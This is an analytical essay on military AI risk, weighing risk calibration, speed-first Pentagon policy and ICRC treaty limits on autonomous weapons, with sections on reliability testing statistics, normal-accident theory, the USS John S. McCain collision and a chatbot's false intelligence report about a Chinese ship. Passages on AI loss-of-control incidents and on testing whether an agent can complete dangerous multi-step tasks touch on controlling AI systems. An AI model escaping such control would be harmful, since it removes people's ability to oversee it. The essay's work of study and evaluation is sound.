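This reply is good, but the two views are less distinct than it makes them seem. If the chance of a mistaken shot is below 1 in 100, the drills cost more than they save, so the case for drills also depends on an estimate, though a rougher one. Some settings, such as carrying fewer rounds, are as robust as drills. The reply is most useful where greater safety means giving up some military value, because the owner must then decide how much to give up. Even there, preparation could backfire if it made officers willing to send out drones they would otherwise have kept in port.

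### Planning for failure since 2018

Danzig's report is cited outside defence policy, including in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Danzig applied the phrase "loss of control" to synthetic biology and other technologies as well as AI, but it has become common in work on AI alone. For example, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness for such incidents.

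In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning without a reliable forecast. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's strategy. Policymakers could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly had no plan for the worst outcomes. Since nobody knows how AI will develop, Chorev and Predd want leaders to prepare for several outcomes, through steps that both reduce risk and improve American competitiveness. Their examples show that a government can prepare for a crisis without knowing when it will come. The examples are less helpful for emergent effects, because a government can plan only for a worst case that someone has imagined.

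*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper mostly about civilian AI, makes a fuller case for preparation. Drawing partly on the theory of normal accidents, Jackson thinks damaging incidents may become persistent. He argues that the country that copes best with them could overtake the one that first developed advanced AI. He describes four futures that all assume large benefits from AI but differ in how much the incidents cost, so they range from a large net benefit to a large net cost.

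Jackson imagines a runner-up that loses 5 percent less to incidents than the leader does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and the leader loses 98 to incidents, for a net gain of 2. The runner-up loses 93.1, for a net gain of 6.9. Even if the runner-up starts five years late, its total gain catches up with the leader's in about two years. But if the leader loses only 20 a year to incidents, the runner-up gains 81 a year to the leader's 80 and needs 400 years to catch up.

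Resilience is therefore most valuable when the costs of AI approach or exceed its benefits. Jackson says it becomes more important as the risk becomes more severe. It may be worthwhile in all four futures, but a government deciding how much to spend on it still needs some idea of which future is likely. Jackson does not reject calibration either. He says prevention is necessary but insufficient, and recommends limiting what AI agents can access and how quickly they can act.

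Most of Danzig's measures also work when no one knows what caused an incident. In the ChinaTalk interview, he raised the case of a cyberattack by an opponent's AI system, which might result from a malfunction, a deliberate order or an accidental release similar to a leak from a biology laboratory. Backup power would help a hospital in each case. The government would still have to decide whether to retaliate, and backup power would give it more time to investigate but no evidence of what the opponent intended.

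By 2025 Danzig still warned about accidents, but he mainly urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. In his view, the first country to acquire new AI cyber capabilities gains a large but short-lived advantage, because it can repair its own software before others attack it and can place exploits (tools for breaking into software) in its opponents' systems to deter them. Repairing software fits his 2018 argument well, since secure systems are harder to sabotage, but placing exploits is harder to reconcile with it. Exploits would add to the complex and opaque interactions he had warned about, and if one were triggered by mistake, the opponent would have good reason to think it was under attack.

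## Two views that reject the choice: moving fastest, and fixed limits

Danzig wants both speed and preparation for accidents. Some officials go further, treating delay as the main danger and accidents as something to accept and learn from. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, wants treaty limits that no commander could relax, whatever the military gain.

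### Delay as the larger risk

The fullest official statement of the speed-first view is a memorandum Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". It tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

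Under the instructions, the newest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Seven leading projects must report how quickly they deploy their products. One of them will build AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Officials should approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war".

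An official who followed the memorandum might apply the patrol drone's looser wartime limit on wrong shots even in peacetime. Like calibration, the speed-first view still involves a judgement about how much risk to accept. But Hegseth makes that judgement once for the whole department, while a supporter of calibration would make it separately for an armed drone and for software that drafts letters.

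Other officials agree with him. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, 2026). The U.S. Navy also has a strategy for getting AI products from industry and allies more quickly.

### The case for speed

The main argument for moving fastest is that a weaker side invites attack. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes the Pentagon as now treating delay as a threat to its readiness and its ability to deter. If falling behind raised the chance of a major war from 1 to 2 percent a year, and such a war would kill 100,000 people, falling behind would cause an average of 1,000 extra deaths a year. Armed forces already accept many accidental deaths for the sake of readiness. Scharre notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race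 Theory* (2021) that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, or over 330 a year. A few more deaths from hastily fielded AI might therefore seem acceptable.

However, an accident could also start the war. If rushed systems added one percentage point a year to the chance of war, the added risk would cancel the whole benefit. The rival may respond by rushing too. Scharre calls this a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to become safer makes others less safe and leads them to react. If both navies cut their preparations short, they will have less reliable drones in the strait and no advantage over each other.

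Supporters of speed can reply that the rival will rush regardless of what the United States does. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster, "even if they're bad". The answer depends partly on whether the rival's pace responds to America's, and the memorandum contains no evidence on that.

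The argument also assumes that adopting a technology late puts a country at a disadvantage. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article, describes several weapons for which this was untrue. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021, so a rival that had ignored rail guns would have lost nothing. The article finds that people generally overestimate what a new technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually. It accepts that military technology has improved enormously since 1945 and treats AI as a different kind of technology. If AI still follows the general pattern, the United States has good reason to invest in it but less reason to hurry each system into service.

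A second argument is that experience makes systems safe. Danzig himself says no exercise fully reproduces what an enemy will do, so some faults will appear only in use. The Department of War wants continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days, and treats failure as a way to learn faster. If the patrol drone has a fault that appears on one mission in 1,000, 100 test runs will probably miss it, but 3,000 missions will almost certainly reveal it.

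But the first sign of the fault may be a shot at a cutter. Scharre illustrates the danger of haste with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The 70 skipped tests might have revealed the danger before the crash did.

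Experience also loses some of its value when the software changes. If a new model arrives every few months, the navy has to start learning again, at least in part. The navy could gain much of the same experience more safely by sending the drone out with its gun locked and recording when it would have fired.

The last argument is that better sensors and aim reduce errors. A weapon that hits what its crew aimed at does less harm to bystanders, and better surveillance makes it easier, at least in principle, to tell soldiers from civilians. The ICRC (2021) replies that this argument confuses aiming at a target with choosing one. A person picks the target of a guided missile, whereas an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a general description, so its user knows less about what it will hit. An armed force can therefore have better sensors without letting the machine choose targets.

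This reply is convincing where a person has time to choose. It is weaker where an attack comes too fast or the enemy has jammed the radio link, because the alternative to an autonomous weapon may then be no weapon. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) adds that civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically advanced wars. That is a fair reason to doubt promises of humane warfare, but it does not separate the effects of the technology from the effects of decisions about whom to attack and how often.

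### Whether competition shortens testing

In 2021 Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race but still worried that competition would shorten testing. He took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which required military spending by two or more rivals to grow abnormally fast because of their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Scharre concluded this was far too little to count as an arms race.

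His conclusion about spending does not make his worry about testing less serious, because military AI could become much more dangerous without meeting Wallace's definition. Even if the $5 billion rose tenfold over five years, the increase would add only about 1.3 percent a year to a $700 billion budget. A navy can also shorten its tests without spending more.

Since then, official language has changed and the weapons have spread. The Pentagon's memorandum refers to "the AI arms race", and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI also say that an arms race is under way. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said that a race towards greater autonomy had already begun, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. AI-assisted weapons have appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle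 East. This does not show that military spending has passed Wallace's threshold, but it suggests that states feel more of the pressure that worried Scharre.

The memorandum gives some support to his worry about testing, though the key sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth tells officials to remove "blockers" to a list that includes data sharing and "test and evaluation and certification". He could mean obstacles that slow testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. The board cannot waive tests that a statute requires, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 still calls for reliable and controllable AI. Neither document shows how much testing the Pentagon has cut.

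### Limits that no commander can relax

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After someone switches it on, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a military vehicle. A landmine is a crude example. The definition includes a patrol drone that picks its own targets, even if a person is watching and can stop it, but not a drone whose operator approves each shot.

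Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out how new rules would restrict the rest. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of use, keep the weapons away from civilians, and make sure that a person could intervene and switch them off. Many of the missile defences that armed forces already use could probably meet these conditions. The ICRC's Cordula Droege describes the aim as drawing red lines rather than banning all autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

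Permitted targets would have to be military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon sent to attack the bus might strike after the soldiers have left. A warship is much less likely to become a civilian object before the weapon strikes.

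These restrictions resemble the features that Scharre thinks an armed force should adjust, but a treaty would bind even the American officials who can waive the Pentagon's own review.

### Law, ethics and accidents

The legal argument is that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, which means distinguishing military targets from civilians and avoiding excessive civilian harm. A commander who does not know what an autonomous weapon will strike must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, for the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. She might manage this for a drone that spends ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea, but if it spends a week in a busy strait, she would have to anticipate every kind of vessel that might pass. Targeting people makes the task harder still, because soldiers gain legal protection as soon as they surrender or are too badly wounded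 to fight.

The ethical argument is that machines should not make decisions about life and death, however rarely they are wrong. If engineers built software that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly and noticed every surrender, much of the legal argument would disappear but the ethical one would remain. A supporter of calibration would have to argue that letting a machine choose who dies is no worse than letting a human choose, or that the lives saved would justify it, because a safer setting would not answer the objection.

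Accidents are a third reason. The ICRC warns that unpredictable weapons could escalate a conflict, and that a malfunction or a hacker could make a remotely controlled weapon start firing by itself. It also fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire weapons designed to target people.

The ICRC urges states to act quickly because a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, could make many remotely controlled weapons autonomous. But the ease of this change also makes a treaty difficult to verify, since an inspector who examined the patrol drone today could not know what software it would run next week. The ICRC points to earlier successes, such as the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before those weapons spread. However, that ban covers a particular kind of device, while autonomy can be one mode of a drone that a state is otherwise free to own.

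The proposed rules would also not cover some routes to escalation. The ICRC's legal paper excludes decision-support systems, so a treaty based on it would not have prevented the false chatbot report about the Chinese ship. It also would not stop a commander from sending a permitted drone into waters that a rival treats as closed.

### The Geneva conference

States considered binding rules at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference*, but the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according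 to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

Both the great powers and other states were divided over a binding agreement. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding one. China was open to a new protocol. The United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week, but would not commit to a treaty.

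The convention's parties decide by consensus, so one objection defeats a proposal, and any opponent can demand weaker wording in return for its agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how this worked on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft no longer promised a treaty, but it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

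The result is a two-year mandate. Anews reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could include a binding protocol. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes this as agreeing to open formal negotiations, but Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiations". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

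Løvold, whose employer Lex International campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian, however, said Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the same report, also says that the United States proposed spending five years agreeing on a mandate, and that in September American and Russian delegates removed from a draft the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States may have been more cooperative than Russia in November, but it was also trying to weaken the rules.

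The previous review conference, in December 2021, ended in much the same way. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that it sent the subject back to experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others. Some campaigners now want willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, as states did for cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind a state that refused to join. It would therefore do least to restrain the armed forces whose drones are most likely to meet in a disputed strait, unless pressure from other countries changed how those forces behaved.

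### After an accident

Once the patrol drone has fired on the cutter, a supporter of speed would want engineers to find the fault and send corrected software to the fleet within days. The other drones would probably stay at sea, because withdrawing them would give up the advantage that justified the risk. The new software could prevent a second shot if the engineers found the right fault, but it would do little to persuade the rival that the first was a mistake. The rival might see the continued patrols as a sign that the shot was deliberate. The memorandum's unclassified text contains no instructions on what to tell a rival after an accident.

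A supporter of fixed limits would first ask whether the drone should have been able to fire without approval. If a treaty banned autonomous fire where civilians were present, using the drone that way in a busy strait would breach the treaty, whether or not the drone's software was faulty. The draft rules that the ICRC discussed in August 2026 would also require states to be able to trace and explain how their weapons operate. Records kept for that purpose could help the drone's owner show that the shot was a malfunction.

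But a treaty could also give the government that owned the drone a reason to hide the truth. If the treaty banned such drones, admitting that this one had fired by itself would mean admitting a violation. The government might instead claim that an officer had ordered the shot in self-defence, and the rival would then have to treat a software fault as a deliberate attack.

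## Can the chance of an accident be estimated?

Calibration depends more than the other approaches on knowing how often the patrol drone will fire by mistake. The obvious way to find out is to run the drone many times and count the mistakes.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the navy runs the drone on n test missions without a wrong shot. If the true chance of a wrong shot on each mission is p, and the missions are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the navy can rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. So 3,000 clean missions support a claim that the drone takes a wrong shot less than once in 1,000 missions, and a claim of less than once in a million needs about 3 million. A single wrong shot among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about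 1 in 630.

The number of tests needed also depends on how much damage one fault can do, which increases with the drone's autonomy. The commander in the earlier example would accept 5 wrong shots per 1,000 missions. If a person approves each shot, so that a fault produces only one wrong shot, the commander can accept a fault on 5 missions in 1,000, and 600 missions without a fault are enough to support the claim that the drone meets that limit. If nobody can intervene and a fault fires all 50 rounds, the commander can accept a fault on only 1 mission in 10,000. The drone then has to be more reliable, and demonstrating that it is takes 30,000 missions without a fault.

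These figures only give an upper limit on the failure rate. Measuring the rate takes longer, because testers must see enough failures to count. According to *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate rare AI failures, measuring the rate of a 1-in-100,000 failure to within about 10 percent takes about 10 million runs. The proposal builds on a method that needs fewer runs because it breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers might first look for runs in which the drone rates a fishing boat as slightly suspicious, then start from those and look for runs in which it rates the boat as a threat, and so on until it fires. If each of five steps happens one time in ten, the probability of a shot is 1 in 100,000, but a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate each step.

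Some safety targets are too strict to verify by practical testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Repairing bugs as they are found does not make the testing time practical. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. Extrapolating from that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last bug that mattered would take about 340,000 years.

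A decision to fire may be easier to test because it comes up rarely and a computer can simulate it quickly. Butler and Finelli estimated that testing would take 16 days for a program that handles one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real-time systems would meet these conditions, and noted that testers must also check whether each answer is correct.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) argues more optimistically that knowing a failure rate to within a factor of ten is enough for meaningful decisions, and that many programs built into equipment are small enough to test millions of times. If a program takes only three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags as input, a 32-core computer could try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs within a day. But no computer could try every image that a drone's camera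 might produce, so testers have to choose a sample, and their estimate of the failure rate depends on which images they choose.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n bound assumes that test missions are independent and resemble the missions the drone will later carry out. Suppose the navy ran its 3,000 missions over 100 days, 30 a day, and the fault depends on the day's light and weather. Missions on the same day would mostly succeed or fail together. The navy would then have closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100.

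Statisticians can partly allow for the possibility that test results are related. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) offer ways to calculate how much confidence a run of tests without failures justifies when the tests may be related. Both rely on randomly generated test cases, which are useful only if they resemble what the software will encounter in service.

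Representative data is harder to collect on war than on weather. According to *Machine Failing*, government auditors found that the US Navy had tested its Aegis combat system on ranges where threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could also tell that a test was about to start when other aircraft left. The audit appeared in 1988, three weeks after an Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner.

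In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because the battery's tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Thousands more tests with regular restarts would have made the Patriot look safer without revealing the danger.

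An enemy also chooses the conditions the drone faces. Suppose one hull marking in a million makes the drone mistake a harmless boat for an attacker. Random tests would almost never find that marking, but a third country that discovered it could paint it on every boat it sent into the strait. *SCARCE* tries to account for such behaviour by estimating failure rates when a given share of users is hostile. In war that share would change, because an enemy will use a trick more often once it works.

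Testing one drone alone gives little information about how two navies' drones will react to each other. Each software update is another reason to test again.

Testers can still estimate the chance of some surprises. If six kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 3,000 runs, the chance that the next run produces a new kind is about 6 in 3,000, by a classic estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper limit on that chance after each test. Unlike many ordinary limits, it stays valid even if testers check it after every run and use it to decide when to stop. This partly answers Danzig, who thinks reliable estimates aren't possible for novel and opaque systems. However, the limit applies to the next patrol only if the patrol resembles the tests.

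The same test results can support very different claims about risk, depending on whether an AI agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in deployment sends it back to the start, we can be 97.5 percent confident that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1 in 100 for up to 169 attempts, but if it keeps its progress, we can claim this for only up to 10 attempts.

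The calculation also assumes that the agent is no better at each step in deployment than it was in testing, which the tests cannot confirm. An accident that requires several errors raises a similar problem. For example, the drone would be more dangerous if it kept a mistaken classification in memory than if it reassessed the cutter each time.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

All these calculations treat a failure as an event with a probability. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that this is often the wrong way to think about software. Engineers traditionally estimate how often each component will fail and combine the results. This works for parts such as valves, which wear out more or less at random, but software does not wear out, and many accidents happen because its requirements were wrong or because working components interacted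 badly.

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during its descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software registered the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements. In another case, a Navy pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. An antenna blocked the dummy's path, so the software, as designed, chose a better-placed missile, which was live.

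Butler and Finelli accept that software is either right or wrong for a given input, but they point out that inputs are unpredictable, so errors still occur at random. On this view, even the lander's design flaw had some probability of causing an error, because the software might or might not have misread the false signals on a particular descent. This answers Leveson only if someone has thought of the relevant inputs. Engineers could have estimated the danger by simulating the leg signals, but if they had left those signals out, they could have run a million simulations without a failure and been confident in a wrong estimate.

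Leveson prefers to look for unsafe combinations and design them out. Her method, STPA, starts with a command that would be dangerous in some situation and works backwards to find how the system could issue it. The US Missile Defense Agency used it on the country's missile defence system. A disguised version of the results shows that operators could switch off all three rules for retiring old radar tracks. If someone then released weapons by mistake, the software could command a launcher to accept firing orders when no missile was approaching, even with every component working as intended.

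A navy could apply this method to the patrol drone before its first mission. The method produces a list of dangers to remove but does not measure the danger that remains, so a commander could not use it to decide whether a patrol was worth the risk. For nuclear command systems, Leveson avoids that decision by ruling out AI altogether, because she thinks nobody can justify enough trust in it.

### Why some organisations have fewer accidents

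The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory in the 1980s, after studying the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The theory concerns systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning one problem quickly leads to another. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is little time to improvise, but complex systems need decisions to be made by people on the spot who understand them. An organisation cannot fully do both, so Perrow expected some accidents to be unavoidable and called them "normal", even if they were rare.

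*Machine Failing* gives a military example from 1979. US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the system at the same time as a brief circuit failure in a ground station. The United States had begun preparing to retaliate before the mistake was discovered.

High-reliability theory holds that some organisations can meet both needs by shifting authority as conditions change. Senior officers set the rules in normal conditions, and experienced operators take over when something goes wrong. These organisations also train constantly and study small failures before they become large ones. Supporters cite the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines as examples, and expect accidents to stay rare while these habits last and to become more common when crews are tired or inexperienced.

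Neither theory gives a failure rate. One accident in a century would be consistent with Perrow's view, while a high-reliability theorist could attribute almost any accident to a lapse in discipline.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theories against the history of American nuclear forces. Because no accidental nuclear war had occurred, he examined how close those forces had come to disaster. He found many close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record and concluded that the history supported Perrow more. He also warned that backup systems can create new dangers by adding complexity.

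Leveson thinks conservative engineering is the main reason no false alarm ended in disaster. Nuclear bombs, for instance, relied on simple mechanical safeguards rather than software for a critical function, and none produced a nuclear explosion in the accidents at Thule and Palomares. This is good evidence for simple safeguards, but little reassurance about an armed drone whose software has to recognise ships.

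### The collision of the John S. McCain

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that both theories begin too late because they focus on how armed forces run a system after receiving it. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions to the concept stage. It examines three accidents (the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain) and one success, the 2021 evacuation from Kabul.

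The McCain had a touch-screen navigation system that reduced the number of sailors needed to steer the ship. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporting for ProPublica, reconstructed what happened near Singapore on 21 August 2017. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, most about the steering, and the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted its automated functions. At about 4:35 a.m. he ordered the crew to switch it to a backup mode. In normal mode, two sailors had to confirm any transfer of steering control between stations. In backup mode, one station could take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

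About 45 minutes later, Sanchez saw that his helmsman was struggling and told a second sailor to take over control of the ship's speed. During the transfer, steering also switched to the second sailor's station. Small green text on each screen showed which station had control, but neither man noticed, and the helmsman called out that he had lost steering.

The crew also transferred the controls for the two propellers one at a time, which left them unlinked. When an officer ordered the ship to slow, the second sailor slowed only the left propeller. The right one kept pushing, and the destroyer swung left into the path of an oil tanker. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

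The steering had not malfunctioned. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the report by the US transport safety agency (NTSB), gives the probable cause as weak oversight by the Navy, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It lists the backup mode and the crew's failure to follow emergency procedures as contributing factors. The agency's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, add that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the crew was acutely fatigued. Pressing an emergency button would probably have prevented the collision.

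Ding puts more weight on how the Navy bought the system. Contractors usually develop military software through a "waterfall" process, moving from fixed requirements to design, construction and then testing. Users mostly comment near the end, when changes are expensive. The finished system may therefore keep confusing controls, dangers that users would have spotted, and known faults that cost too much to fix. The Navy did not consult its own human factors experts about modernising the McCain's controls. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

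For the Kabul evacuation, the Air Force used planning software that its Kessel Run unit had developed through repeated trials with users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made fixes within 12 hours. The operation flew out more than 120,000 people.

These cases are good evidence that the way an armed force buys software can contribute to accidents, but they do not measure how much. Ding does not compare accident rates for software developed in the two ways, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. The McCain findings on training and fatigue also fit high-reliability theory about as well as Ding's theory.

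Leveson would object to Ding's remedy. She thinks it is nonsensical to start building safety-critical software before specifying its requirements, and she partly attributes the Space Shuttle software's very low error rate to detailed specification. Ding accepts that nuclear command systems may need their requirements specified first. Designers can combine the two proposals by consulting sailors early and still settling the requirements before writing code.

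Engineers on the McCain were describing its navigation system as unstable by March 2017, a warning that someone could have counted. But according to Miller and colleagues, the Navy's system for tracking major equipment problems held no reports about the navigation system until 2018.

### What airlines can measure

Civil aviation is the best example supporters of calibration have of a system whose accident rate can be estimated. A passenger flight depends on complex software and a fallible crew, often in crowded airspace, but safety authorities know roughly how often airliners crash because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year. If there were 40 million flights a year and one in 5 million ended in a fatal accident, five years would produce about 40 accidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about 30 percent.

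That count would include accidents caused by bad requirements and strange interactions, even if nobody had foreseen them. Even if Perrow is right that some accidents are unavoidable, their rate can be known, as it can for burst tyres. Leveson's objection is also weaker here, because counting crashes does not require an estimate for each component.

However, airlines get these numbers from aircraft already in service. Before a new design flies, its engineers face the limits that Butler and Finelli describe. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability for software. To make the task easier, Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting components low enough for engineers to analyse them accurately. A neural network that recognises ships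 is hard to simplify in this way.

Measuring accident rates in service requires frequent use, shared incident reports, and designs that stay stable long enough for the record to remain relevant. Some military AI is used often enough. Staff use chatbots so much that an armed force could measure the chatbots' error rate by checking a random sample of answers, and a fleet of drones could build up a useful record of steering errors. Shots in combat are much rarer. Two of the Patriot missile system's eleven engagements in 2003 were wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

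An armed force can collect reports from its own units, though the McCain's case suggests that even this can fail. According to *Machine Failing*, military inquiries also tend to avoid examining how a system was designed, and the 153-page report on the Vincennes never mentioned the contractor behind its combat system. Rival forces are even less likely to share such details with each other, because a description of a drone's mistakes could help an enemy cause them.

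Stable designs are possible, as long-serving air defence systems show, but the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models makes them harder to maintain. If the navy runs 3,000 patrols a year with one version of the software and sees no wrong shots, it can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. If it changes the software every month, each version gets only 250 patrols, and with no wrong shots the navy can claim only a rate below 1.2 in 100. Some of the older evidence would still be relevant after a small update, but the navy would have to judge how much. Differences between ships cause a similar problem. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* found that the consoles and software versions of the McCain's navigation system varied between ships, so a fleet-wide count would have combined several designs.

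Ding doubts that lessons from airlines carry over to combat, because airlines put safety first while armed forces must weigh it against military effectiveness. A navy that accepts more accidents can still count them. Its changing priorities are a bigger problem, because in a crisis commanders may send drones closer to a rival and give them more freedom to fire. The navy could use years of safe peacetime patrols to estimate reliably how often its drones collide with other vessels, but it could only guess roughly how often they would fire at the wrong vessel in a crisis.

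## Does human supervision lower the risk?

A navy that can only guess how often its patrol drone will propose a wrong shot may still hope that a person will catch the mistake. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported an incident involving a chatbot in which the target was a cargo ship. People missed a mistake at first, then caught it.

### The misidentified Chinese ship

According to Lillis and Cohen, an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest that came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and reached the wrong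 conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

Commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to board the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage.

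These details come from unnamed CNN sources, four of whom said the military had moved towards an interception. Retellings of CNN's story differ on which sources gave the other details. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes the boarding preparations to two of the four. Gulf News' *False AI intel on nuclear cargo pushed US to brink of clash* adds that two others described aircraft already in the air, while Ynetnews attributes both details to all four. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted.

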